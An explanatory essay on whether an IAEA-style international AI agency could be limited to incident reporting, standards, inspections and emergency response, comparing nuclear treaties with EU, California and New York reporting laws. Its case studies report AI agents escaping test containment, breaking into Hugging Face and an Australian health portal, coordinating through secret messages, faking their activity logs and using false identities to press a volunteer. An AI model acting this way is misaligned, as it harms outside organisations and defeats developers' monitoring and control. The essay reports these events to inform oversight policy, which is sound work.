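# Could an international AI agency be limited to incident reporting, standards, inspections and emergency response?

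## What the IAEA does, and the proposals to copy all or part of it

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation based in Vienna. It promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology, publishes safety standards for it, and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Since 2023, technology executives, the UN Secretary-General and some scholars have suggested a similar body for artificial intelligence. Their proposals mostly concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

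The proposals differ a good deal in how much power the new agency would have. Some include frontier controls, which are binding limits on frontier AI such as caps on training, licences, bans on certain systems or a power to block a release. A limited agency would only collect incident reports, set standards, carry out inspections and help in emergencies. It could not cap, license or forbid AI development.

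Some of the IAEA's work resembles the modest design and some goes well beyond it, so two people who call for "an IAEA for AI" may want quite different things.

### Structure and origins

The idea goes back to 1953, when President Eisenhower presented his "Atoms for Peace" plan to the United Nations. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian summary of a sceptical essay in *Foreign Affairs*, says he offered countries access to nuclear technology if they agreed not to put it to military use. The agency's founding treaty, the IAEA Statute, followed in October 1956. The agency could start only once eighteen states had ratified the treaty, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States, and it did so in 1957. The founders evidently saw no point in an agency that most of the leading nuclear states had not joined, and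 an AI agency would face a similar question about the United States and China.

The agency had 179 members by April 2026, according to *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*, a reference page by NTI, a non-profit in Washington. North Korea is the best known of the 16 states that are not members. All members meet once a year in the General Conference, where each has one vote and the budget needs a two-thirds majority.

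A smaller Board of Governors makes most of the substantive decisions. The outgoing Board picks the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced member of each world region that the ten leave out. The General Conference elects 22 more, by region. The technical leaders thus always have seats, but none has a veto. Each governor has one vote, and a simple majority decides most matters. A Director General heads the staff for a four-year term. The staff may not take instructions from any government or reveal industrial secrets they learn at work. AI companies would presumably insist on at least the same protection for their own secrets.

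The agency is weakest at enforcement. If inspectors find that a state has broken its commitments, they tell the Director General, who passes the finding to the Board. The Board calls on the state to comply and reports the case to all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. It can also cut off assistance and ask for materials back, and the General Conference can suspend the state's membership rights. These penalties have little effect on a state that receives no help from the agency. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, points out that the IAEA does technical research, inspects and weighs evidence, but leaves punishment to the Security Council and individual governments. Any of the Council's five permanent members can block a decision there.

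In its first decade the agency also had little to enforce. The Statute let it check only materials and facilities that it had supplied or arranged, and anything else that states asked it to check. Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the first guidelines covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Meanwhile, according to Digi24, President Kennedy thought in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have the bomb within ten years.

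The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, changed the IAEA's position by requiring states without nuclear weapons that join the treaty to accept comprehensive checks by the agency. Article III also restricts exports of nuclear material and processing equipment to states that do not comply. The five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises do not have to accept these checks. Copying that exemption for AI would work badly, because inspectors would check the countries that are behind but not the countries that are ahead, where the most capable and least understood systems first appear.

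### Safety functions and safeguards

The IAEA's work on accidents and its work on weapons have different legal bases, and a lot of confusion about "an IAEA for AI" comes from treating them as the same.

The safety functions are the largely advisory work on accident prevention: standards, peer reviews, exchange of information about incidents, and emergency help. The Statute authorises the agency to write safety standards. The agency applies them to its own operations and to projects that use materials or services it has provided, but to a state's other activities only if the state asks. In a peer review, foreign experts visit at a state's invitation and make recommendations, which the state may decline. The IAEA's yearly report to members on nuclear safety also lists conventions, "non-legally binding instruments", transport, radioactive waste and emergency preparedness, alongside the standards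 and reviews.

Although this work is largely advisory, some of it rests on treaties that bind the states that join them. VCDNP (2025), a research centre in Vienna, lists four: the conventions on early notification of an accident and on assistance after one (both 1986), the Convention on Nuclear Safety (1996), and a joint convention on spent fuel and radioactive waste (2001). None of them gives the agency the power to close a reactor.

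Safeguards are the IAEA's treaty-based checks that nuclear material is not diverted to weapons. They are a form of verification, which means using technical means and access to check whether a party keeps a commitment. The state and the agency must sign a safeguards agreement before the checks can begin. According to NTI, inspectors then regularly visit nuclear facilities, compare the state's records with the material on site, and maintain the agency's instruments and cameras. Safeguards inspectors account for nuclear material, while safety reviewers assess whether a plant could hurt people, so a safeguards inspector would have nothing to report about a badly run plant whose accounts were accurate.

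The IAEA's safety and safeguards roles were less clearly separated at the start. Article XII of the Statute, on safeguards, also lets inspectors check health and safety measures, but only in the agency's own projects or where the parties have asked for safeguards. In practice, for the great majority of the world's reactors, the agency's role in safety has been advisory, while the obligations on weapons have been binding.

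A limited agency's incident reporting, standards and emergency help come from the IAEA's safety work. Inspection could come from either safety or safeguards, and writers on AI seldom say which they mean. If inspections are peer review missions, the agency copies almost nothing from safeguards, but if they are visits that states have promised to accept, it copies part of the compulsory system and needs some version of the treaty behind it.

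### From OpenAI's post to Belfield's agency

The modern discussion began on 22 May 2023, when Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published a blog post for OpenAI. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) argued that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for efforts to build AI far beyond human ability. The body's authority would begin at a capability threshold, which is a level of measured AI ability that triggers a stated duty or response, or at a level of resources such as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Above that threshold, the body could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely a developer deployed a system and how it secured it. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever thought that tracking compute and energy use would make this workable.

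They went further in a separate passage on coordination, suggesting that leading developers could agree to limit the annual growth of frontier AI capability, with the new organisation backing up the agreement. This would be a direct control on frontier development. The post exempted systems below the threshold, and said that companies could start adopting parts of the scheme voluntarily, with individual countries following. It did not mention incident reporting or emergency response. The proposal that made the IAEA comparison popular therefore had very little to do with the IAEA's safety functions, apart from the reference to standards.

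Three weeks later, at a press conference on 12 June 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that he would favour an AI agency "inspired by" the IAEA and added, as Global News reported, that only member states could create one. Fortune (2023), carrying an Associated Press report, described the model he had in mind as a knowledge-based body with some regulatory powers, which would be much weaker than the authority OpenAI proposed. In July he put the idea to the Security Council. According to the United Nations text of the speech, he named the IAEA as a model alongside the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets standards for air travel, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research but does not regulate. The new entity would pool expertise, help countries to benefit from AI, and administer "internationally-agreed mechanisms of monitoring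 and governance". He did not specify those mechanisms, so the description would fit a limited agency as well as a strict one.

Haydn Belfield, then at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, thought the 2023 discussion had lacked a substantive proposal, and in September 2024 he proposed an International AI Agency. It would develop standards, monitor and inspect, and promote research and the wide sharing of the benefits. He takes the combination of promotion and checking from the IAEA's Statute. He says the agency would not seek to prevent frontier AI development.

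The scheme rests on national rules, under which governments would apply extra scrutiny to any model trained with more than a set amount of compute, around 10<sup>26</sup> operations in the rules of that time. Belfield prefers capability as a measure in principle, but developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, so the scheme uses compute as a proxy. Developers would first notify their government of a large training run, then submit a risk assessment, and might in time need approval to begin. The international agency would align these national systems and check that each country applied them.

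He expects it to grow in five stages:

1. AI security institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models (the UK's AISI and the US CAISI are examples), evaluate the new generation of models.
2. The institutes build a network for sharing information and testing together.
3. Governments agree on common standards at the AI summits.
4. Someone begins to check compliance, at first by simple means such as seeing whether companies have published what they promised.
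5. Inspectors try out audits of the largest data centres.

Everything up to the third stage is close to a limited agency. Belfield also proposes a separate Secure Chips Agreement, his equivalent of the NPT, under which states could not import the most advanced AI chips unless the agency had certified their rules. This gives his agency a penalty that the limited one lacks, and it gives states a reason to join. The agreement also affects which states are likely to be members. Belfield thinks the more likely outcome is an agency of US allies without China, one of the two leading AI states, partly because China objects to existing chip export controls.

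Belfield calls the agency's AI safety rules "safeguards" throughout, and at one point likens shared testing practice to IAEA safeguards "for assessing nuclear safety". But nuclear safeguards do not assess safety. Treating the two as the same helps his argument, because it gives the prestige of compulsory nuclear inspection to what would be voluntary coordination on standards for at least several years.

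### Three objections, and the case for a smaller body

Belfield lists three criticisms of the full analogy. The first is that states agreed on the scale of the nuclear problem in 1957 but do not agree on the risk from frontier AI. The second is that AI is intangible software, which inspectors cannot count as they count uranium. The third is that the IAEA has itself failed and so is a poor model.

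On the first, he answers that governments already accept that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that testing will produce evidence where the science is unsettled. This reply is fair but incomplete, because concern about national security can push a government to race as easily as to cooperate. Wasil notes that nothing in AI has made the danger as plain as the use of atomic weapons did in the Second World War. More recently, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed that advanced models left their test environments and gained unauthorised access to the internet. According to Digi24's summary, the *Foreign Affairs* essay expresses doubt that such incidents alone will create lasting political pressure, because they have so far done no large-scale damage.

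The second objection is stronger than Belfield allows, though he is right about part of it. A trained model is a file, but making one at the frontier takes huge, visible facilities. He projects that a leading training run in 2030 could draw 5 gigawatts and use tens of millions of chips. He also notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each item on the main nuclear export-control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers. He says the scheme would be much less attractive if progress stopped depending on scale or if developers learned to spread training over many sites.

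Critics think something like this is already happening. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* cites large-scale smuggling of advanced chips to China and steady gains in algorithmic efficiency. It concludes that AI has no input that a group of states can withhold as they withhold plutonium. The same worry came up in Moscow in October 2026, when Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy called an IAEA for AI unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control (Lenta.ru, *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*). The two sides are partly talking about different stages, since monitoring can plausibly find a giant training run but cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

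Belfield cites assessments that the IAEA has been remarkably successful at building consensus and detecting non-compliance. The *Foreign Affairs* essay focuses instead on which states got the bomb. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan all built it, while South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes under heavy American pressure. These claims are compatible, because the agency has a good record of establishing facts but depends on powerful states for any action that follows.

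These objections apply mainly to safeguards and frontier controls, which is much of the case for a smaller body. Engineers can read another country's accident report without sharing its government's view of superintelligence, and an agency can publish a testing standard without counting chips. A limited agency would impose no penalties, so the lack of an enforcer would matter less.

There is also a good positive argument in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, by Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. He observes that governments have common ground on AI, because hardly anyone wants systems to go rogue or biological weapons to become easy to make. He thinks it may be possible to negotiate bare minimum standards for safety and security and then audit everyone with very large amounts of computing power. Each party would then know that the others were at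 least doing the basics, and would feel less pressure to abandon caution.

Brundage also warns that rules everyone can accept may cover only the most egregious risks, and that the agency would have no way to deal with a party that refused to follow them. He thinks inspectors could keep track of the ten largest data centres but would struggle with the top hundred, and might never learn that a company had switched off a safety feature because it slowed the work down.

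No single camp appears to advocate an agency limited to incident reporting, standards, inspections and emergency response. Wasil comes closest. Relaying earlier work, he names safety standards, monitoring and inspections, an emergency response system, and information-sharing as IAEA functions that could apply to AI, and adds that the agency helps with incident reporting. But his own interest is in verifying agreements that restrict certain dangerous AI development, which would go far beyond these four functions. The AI Frontiers essay rejects the nuclear model altogether and would set standards through existing institutions such as ICAO and the International Telecommunication Union instead of a new agency. Trager and colleagues, whose 2023 plan Belfield discusses, would have an international body certify whole jurisdictions and leave the inspection of firms to each country.

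| Function | OpenAI | Belfield | Wasil's list | Brundage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | No | Not among the three tasks | Yes | No |
| Standards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, a bare minimum |
| Inspections or audits | Yes | Yes, in later stages | Yes | Yes, of the largest computing sites |
| Emergency response | No | Not among the three tasks | Yes | No |
| Limits on development or release | Yes | Through national approval and denial of chips | Not in the list | No |

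Standards and inspections have many advocates, but incident reporting and emergency response are missing from three of the table's four columns, even though they are the least demanding parts of the IAEA's work. One likely reason is that the proposals from 2023 and 2024 were written to prevent a future danger, at a time when there were few serious events to report.

That has changed, and it is now partly clear what the two neglected functions would cover. The events most in need of reporting are control incidents, in which a highly capable AI agent takes significant action that nobody directed and that breaches the limits of its task or of human oversight. A reporting system should also cover near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Several of the recent disclosures concern containment, the measures that keep an AI system under test or training from reaching outside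 networks and systems. Containment is an obvious subject for a common standard, and when a containment failure crosses a border, people in the affected country need to know whom to contact.

### Four questions to ask of any function

The words "inspection" and "reporting" are too general to show what a government would be agreeing to. That depends on what information leaves the country, whom the state lets in, what activity it gives up, and what happens if it refuses.

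The Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) is one of the IAEA's safety functions. A team compares a country's arrangements for regulating nuclear and radiation safety with the IAEA's standards, then writes a report with recommendations, suggestions and examples of good practice, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time* (2024). The state shares information about its rules and how its regulator works, and admits foreign experts on dates it has agreed to. It doesn't have to give up any activity. It faces no penalty if it never invites a team or ignores the report, though its neighbours may draw their own conclusions. Governments do use such services. The United Arab Emirates asked for an advisory mission after an incident at its Barakah nuclear plant in May 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA commends UAE’s emergency response to May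 17 Barakah nuclear plant incident* (2026).

In a routine safeguards inspection, a country that has joined the NPT without nuclear weapons gives the agency records of its nuclear material and the design details of its facilities. It lets the agency's inspectors in repeatedly and leaves their cameras running between visits. The inspections check whether the country is keeping its promise to forgo nuclear weapons. If it refuses to cooperate, the case goes to the agency's Board, which can refer it to the UN Security Council. The current case is Iran, which the Board referred to the Council in September 2026 by 23 votes to three, when inspectors had had no access to key sites since June 2025 (Al-Monitor, 2026). Russia and China, which both hold a veto in the Council, voted against.

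For a limited agency, the answer to the third question is always "nothing", because any function that made a state give up a kind of AI development would be a frontier control. The other three answers depend on the design. A data centre audit places little burden on a government that has invited it and can ignore the findings, but under Belfield's chip agreement the same audit could determine whether the country may keep buying advanced chips.

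## Incident reporting

Any reporting system has to settle which events count, who reports them, to whom and how fast, what stays confidential, who investigates, and how others at risk of the same accident learn from it. Nuclear power divides these tasks among a treaty for emergencies, a confidential exchange of technical reports, and a public severity scale. AI has a few laws in Europe and in American states and some voluntary guidance, but no country has a duty to warn another.

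### The three nuclear arrangements

A Soviet reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. Other governments found out two days later, after workers at the Forsmark plant in Sweden detected contamination that had not come from their own reactors. States adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September, and it entered into force a month later.

Article 1 of the Early Notification Convention requires a state to report an accident only if radioactive material has escaped or probably will, and the release may cross a border and affect radiological safety in another country. A state need not report a serious accident whose effects stay within its borders. The duty falls on the state, not the company that runs the plant, so a government can comply only if its own laws make operators tell it first. The state must notify the countries that may be affected, either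 directly or through the IAEA, and the IAEA informs other members.

The convention requires a state to report an accident "forthwith" and sets no more specific deadline. The state first gives the time, place and nature of the accident, then sends the likely cause, the size of the release and the weather data as it learns them. The state can ask for some of this information to stay confidential. The convention doesn't give the IAEA a right to investigate, and it sets no penalty for a state that fails to report.

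Most lessons in reactor safety come from much smaller events, such as a valve that failed in a test. Countries voluntarily report these events to the Incident Reporting System (IRS), now officially the International Reporting System for Operating Experience, which the IAEA runs with the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA). A plant reports an event to its regulator under national law. A national coordinator then picks out the events that other countries could learn from and writes up the causes, the safety significance and the corrective action. Regulators and operators in the participating countries can read the reports but the public cannot, though the two agencies publish overviews of the main lessons. An IRS report can take months because the country analyses the event first.

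The IAEA and the NEA introduced the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) in 1990 to communicate the severity of events to the public. It runs from 1 to 7, and each step up is meant to represent an event about ten times as severe. Raters consider harm to people and the environment, damage to barriers inside the facility, and how many layers of protection failed. An event that hurt nobody can still reach level 3 if enough protection was lost. The country where the event happened rates it, and early ratings can be badly wrong. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident at 4, then at 5, and a month after the tsunami at 7.

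None of the three settles who investigates. In August 1986 Soviet experts explained the Chernobyl accident at a meeting in Vienna, and an IAEA advisory group based its first report on their account. The report put most of the blame on the operators, but it was limited by the evidence that the reactor's owner, the Soviet state, chose to supply. In 1992 the group revised its findings and gave much more weight to faults in the reactor's design.

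### What counts as an AI incident

Neighbouring countries can measure a radioactive release, but AI has no equivalent physical quantity. In July 2025 there was still no consensus on what an AI incident was, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Its working definition is based on effects and covers both events that did harm and near misses. The OECD, the group of mostly rich countries to which the NEA belongs, makes a similar distinction, calling an event an incident if it led to harm and a hazard if it could plausibly have done so.

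In February 2025 the OECD also published a common reporting framework for AI incidents. It is essentially a form with 29 fields, seven of them compulsory for anyone who uses it, covering details such as what happened, which system was involved and who was harmed. No government has to fill it in. The OECD's monitor of incidents and hazards collects cases from the news. As Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* observes, it is therefore not a register of failures that developers find in private tests.

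Three American agencies approached the problem from the other end on 16 October 2026. They were the federal standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cyber-defence agency CISA, and their definition depends on what the agent did, whether or not anyone suffered. Under NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's limits on the task or its means of human oversight. Those limits can be implicit. The action can take place in development, in testing or in use, and need not touch an outsider. (The agencies write "super intelligence", but they mean the agents that companies are training today.)

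They also distinguish a control incident, in which an AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target. An agent that hacks a stranger's server causes both, but one that makes an unauthorised payment or operates machinery without permission may cause only a control incident.

"Uninstructed" excludes anything that the operator or an attacker told the agent to do. If a criminal hides commands in a web page and the agent obeys them, the agencies do not treat the result as primarily a control incident. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarizes the test as whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. This exclusion suits research into why agents misbehave, but it works poorly as a trigger for urgent reports, because nobody may know on the first day whether an attacker was involved. A reporting rule should instead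 depend on what people can observe, such as an agent active on a system it should not have been using, and leave the cause to be determined later.

A British case shows how much the choice of definition matters. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave advanced agents a cybersecurity challenge, and in 10 of 122 runs they took a total of 19 unsanctioned real-world actions. One agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and used false identities to press a volunteer to accept it, but the volunteer refused. AISI published the results on 4 August and found no resulting harm. Eurasia Review rightly warns against reading 10 in 122 as a failure rate for ordinary products, since the testers had allowed open internet access and switched off some safeguards to test the agents' full capabilities.

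The significant actions among these are control incidents under the American definition, but all of them are near misses under a definition based on harm, and a law that covers only actual harm would ignore them. The American document has its own near-miss category, for events that did not become control incidents but easily could have, which is a much lower threshold. Two countries could therefore exchange "near-miss reports" for years while counting different kinds of events.

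AI has no counterpart to the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES). NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that each organisation set up severity scores, but list a common scale as future work. INES rates events partly by how much protection was lost. This would be worth copying, because an AI scale could then give a serious rating to a containment failure that hurt nobody.

### The duties in the EU, California and New York

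The most extensive reporting duty now in force is Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (roughly, the frontier models) to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Article 3 defines a serious incident as one that results in death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

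A code of practice gives the vague deadline some numbers. It is voluntary, but a company that signs can use it to show that it complies with the Act, and Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both signed. The time allowed runs from the moment when the company learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
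- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of a model
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment

Updates follow every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days after the incident ends. The code lists cybersecurity breaches separately, but the Act's definition does not, and this difference became important in the summer of 2026.

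The AI Office has had enforcement powers over these providers since 2 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Office can demand documents, with fines for incorrect or misleading answers, and can evaluate a model itself if the answers are not enough. The Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August. No other authority described here has comparable powers to investigate a frontier model after an incident.

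California's SB 53, signed in 2025, applies to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The statute lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
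4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) lists the model behaviors that would qualify, including carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading its developer's control. So the drafters had agents escaping human control in mind, but late amendments limited several categories to actual harm.

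A developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering an incident, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the report is short and covers what happened, when, and whether use of a frontier model was involved. The public cannot obtain it through a records request. The state may share it with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but the list does not include foreign governments or international bodies. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that members of the public can also file reports, and that the office sends the governor and legislature an anonymised summary each year. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, whereas the EU can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its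 worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

California has a second channel that gets less attention. Large developers must send the same office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and the copy of the bill published by Sidley provides for a confidential way to submit them. These summaries could reveal a problem inside a company before an accident, but they give only the company's own assessment of risk and don't record what its agents did.

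New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law take effect at the start of 2027. Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that both laws cut the reporting deadline to 72 hours but keep essentially the same definition of a reportable incident as California, and that no AI breakout so far has clearly met that definition. A shorter deadline will make little difference if hardly any event has to be reported.

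| | Early Notification Convention | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Radioactive release that may affect another country | Serious harm; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Mostly death, injury or catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | Essentially the same as California |
| Who reports | The state | The model's provider | The developer; the public may too | The developer |
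| To whom | Affected states and the IAEA | The EU's AI Office | State Office of Emergency Services | State authorities |
| Deadline | "Forthwith" | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| In force | 1986 | Duties since 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | 2026 | January 2027 |

### The Hugging Face breach under each regime

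In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal cybersecurity test got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. OpenAI's August technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The San Francisco news site Mission Local, citing an investigation by the research non-profit METR, reports that around 1,200 agents found a message board that other agents had set up, and that 700 joined the attack.

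If the incident was discovered on 20 July, the European code's five-day deadline for reporting a cybersecurity breach was 25 July. California's 15-day deadline would have been 4 August if its law had applied, and New York's 72-hour deadline would have been 23 July if its law had been in force. No US federal law clearly required a report, according to Fischer and Presta. OpenAI told the public before the end of July, sooner than California's law would have required.

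At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold", and a spokesperson told Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. The first three categories do not fit, since nobody died or was injured and the damage was far from catastrophic. The deception category is more arguable. According to METR, the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving the developer to get round its monitoring. The law exempts only tests designed to elicit that behaviour, and this one measured hacking skill. But the state would also have to find a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the statute does not say how to measure that.

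In Europe, OpenAI notified the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta think the EU AI Act's definition of a reportable incident arguably excludes the attack, because the attack caused no death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches, but it is not binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, think the breach was reportable but future incidents may not be.

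Some lawyers also doubt that the Act covers a model still under test. A Commission official told reporters that it does not apply during testing but does once the model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened here. Punto Informatico writes that this broad interpretation could set off the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies. The official's reading is a reasonable way to protect Europeans, but under it a developer learns whether it had a duty only after its containment has failed, and a near miss inside the laboratory never creates one.

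Even so, the European system led to a follow-up. According to Fischer and Presta, the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The Office had consulted its panel of independent scientists before sending the two companies questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. California's attorney general has announced an investigation, but it did not begin with a report under SB 53.

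An international duty modelled on the 1986 convention would have obliged the US government to warn other countries whose organisations or citizens might be affected. That would have added rather little in late July, when the breach was already public and the EU had been told, but it could have mattered more earlier in the year. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used a German wiki for software developers to leave results and hints for one another. Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026) reports that the four researchers who investigated this counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. Some of the agents also probed the site for security flaws. Mission Local reports that OpenAI noticed irregular activity as early as May.

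If other governments had received a report in May or June, they would have learned that agents were coordinating outside their permitted channels weeks before a large group of agents did so to attack a company. Other developers could then have checked their own test environments. But the 1986 convention would not have required such a report, because it covers emergencies that are about to affect a neighbouring country. The IRS is a closer model, because it collects reports of minor events so that others can learn from them. Under either system, OpenAI would first have had to tell the US government.

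### Eighty-four days in Australia

The breach of an Australian government website is a better argument for a notification treaty. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days later.

Fischer and Presta say that OpenAI waited about a month after discovering the breach, then sent an email to a general public inbox. So OpenAI was unaware of the breach for roughly 54 days, then took another 30 to report it. A legal deadline could have prevented most of the 30-day delay, but only better monitoring could have helped OpenAI discover the breach sooner. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its internal investigation.

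The nuclear system avoids this mistake by keeping two reports separate. A state sends a short alert at once under the convention, and a full analysis may follow through the IRS months later. OpenAI in effect treated an alert as an analysis. The convention requires every member to name an authority and a point of contact for these alerts, and the IAEA keeps the list. A similar list for AI would cost almost nothing.

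The case also fits the convention's cross-border test far better than the Hugging Face breach does, because a company in one country accidentally interfered with another country's public services. A similar treaty would have required the United States to tell Australia as soon as it knew, but this duty would have had little effect without an American law requiring OpenAI to tell the US government. Australia is now considering its own laws, which could require foreign developers to report intrusions to it directly, though they would be harder to enforce against a company with few assets in the country.

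Others besides Australia also learned of incidents late. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and according to Fischer and Presta, Google told the public almost two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga points to a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, which went undetected for 72 days. He also complains that the American practices address organisations that train or test agents, while most of the victims were doing neither. He is right about the stated audience, but the document also recommends that developers coordinate with affected parties and open a channel for outsiders to report problems.

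### What GovAI would change

GovAI, a research organisation that works on AI policy, published *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* on 18 September. In it, Zaheed Kara argues that existing laws do not reliably get incidents reported, independently investigated or used to improve safety. He points out that although several jurisdictions had reporting laws, the public learned of recent cases only from independent researchers and from disclosures by AI companies, victims and government testers.

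Two of his seven recommendations are to make near misses reportable and to include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. An earlier paper, *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), which compared frontier AI with nuclear power and aviation, instead called for a legal duty to report incidents after a model's deployment. Most of the serious cases of 2026 happened before deployment, with models that the public could not yet use.

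Near-miss reporting can generate too many reports. If a developer ran a thousand tests like AISI's and its agents misbehaved at the same rate, it would have about 80 runs to report. Ordinary tests are much more restricted and should produce fewer, but a regulator could still receive more trivial reports than it can handle. This is another reason to agree on a severity scale. The IRS limits the number of reports by having national coordinators select which ones to send.

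Kara would also require independent investigations of the most serious incidents and near misses, with rules on which data developers must preserve and more reliable ways to trace an agent to the company that runs it. The Hugging Face inquiry shows why investigations need to be independent. OpenAI invited METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, to investigate, and their report was useful. But Mission Local found that OpenAI had limited them to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, despite the irregularities in May. They had also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. Their report covers what the agents did in much more detail than what the company did wrong, much as the first Chernobyl report covered the operators more than the reactor.

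His remaining proposals are a trial of "safe harbour" rules, which would protect companies from some penalties if they report early and candidly, and a duty to plan repairs. Someone would check that the repairs happen and that other developers hear the lessons. The EU has no routine requirement to share lessons across the industry, and California's anonymised yearly summary is a slow way to warn a competitor about a fault in a widely used testing tool. Companies can also tell one another directly. Before the summer's disclosures, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argued in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) for stronger channels to get "timely notification of actionable information" to the right people.

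### Whether governments could start now

At an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission on 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister Lawrence Wong proposed a small pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* reports that he wants interested countries to agree first on categories of incident and what information to share, then work out a secure way to exchange it. He compared this to aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes. Taking part would be voluntary, according to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*. Wong also pointed out that governments and businesses see failures themselves, as users, so not every report has to come from a developer.

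The main components of an incident reporting system already exist. The OECD has a form, the American agencies have a definition, the AI Office receives reports, and a group of scientists has proposed a registry. A pilot could plausibly begin within months. Four obstacles could limit how much people learn from it, and some are worse than in the nuclear case.

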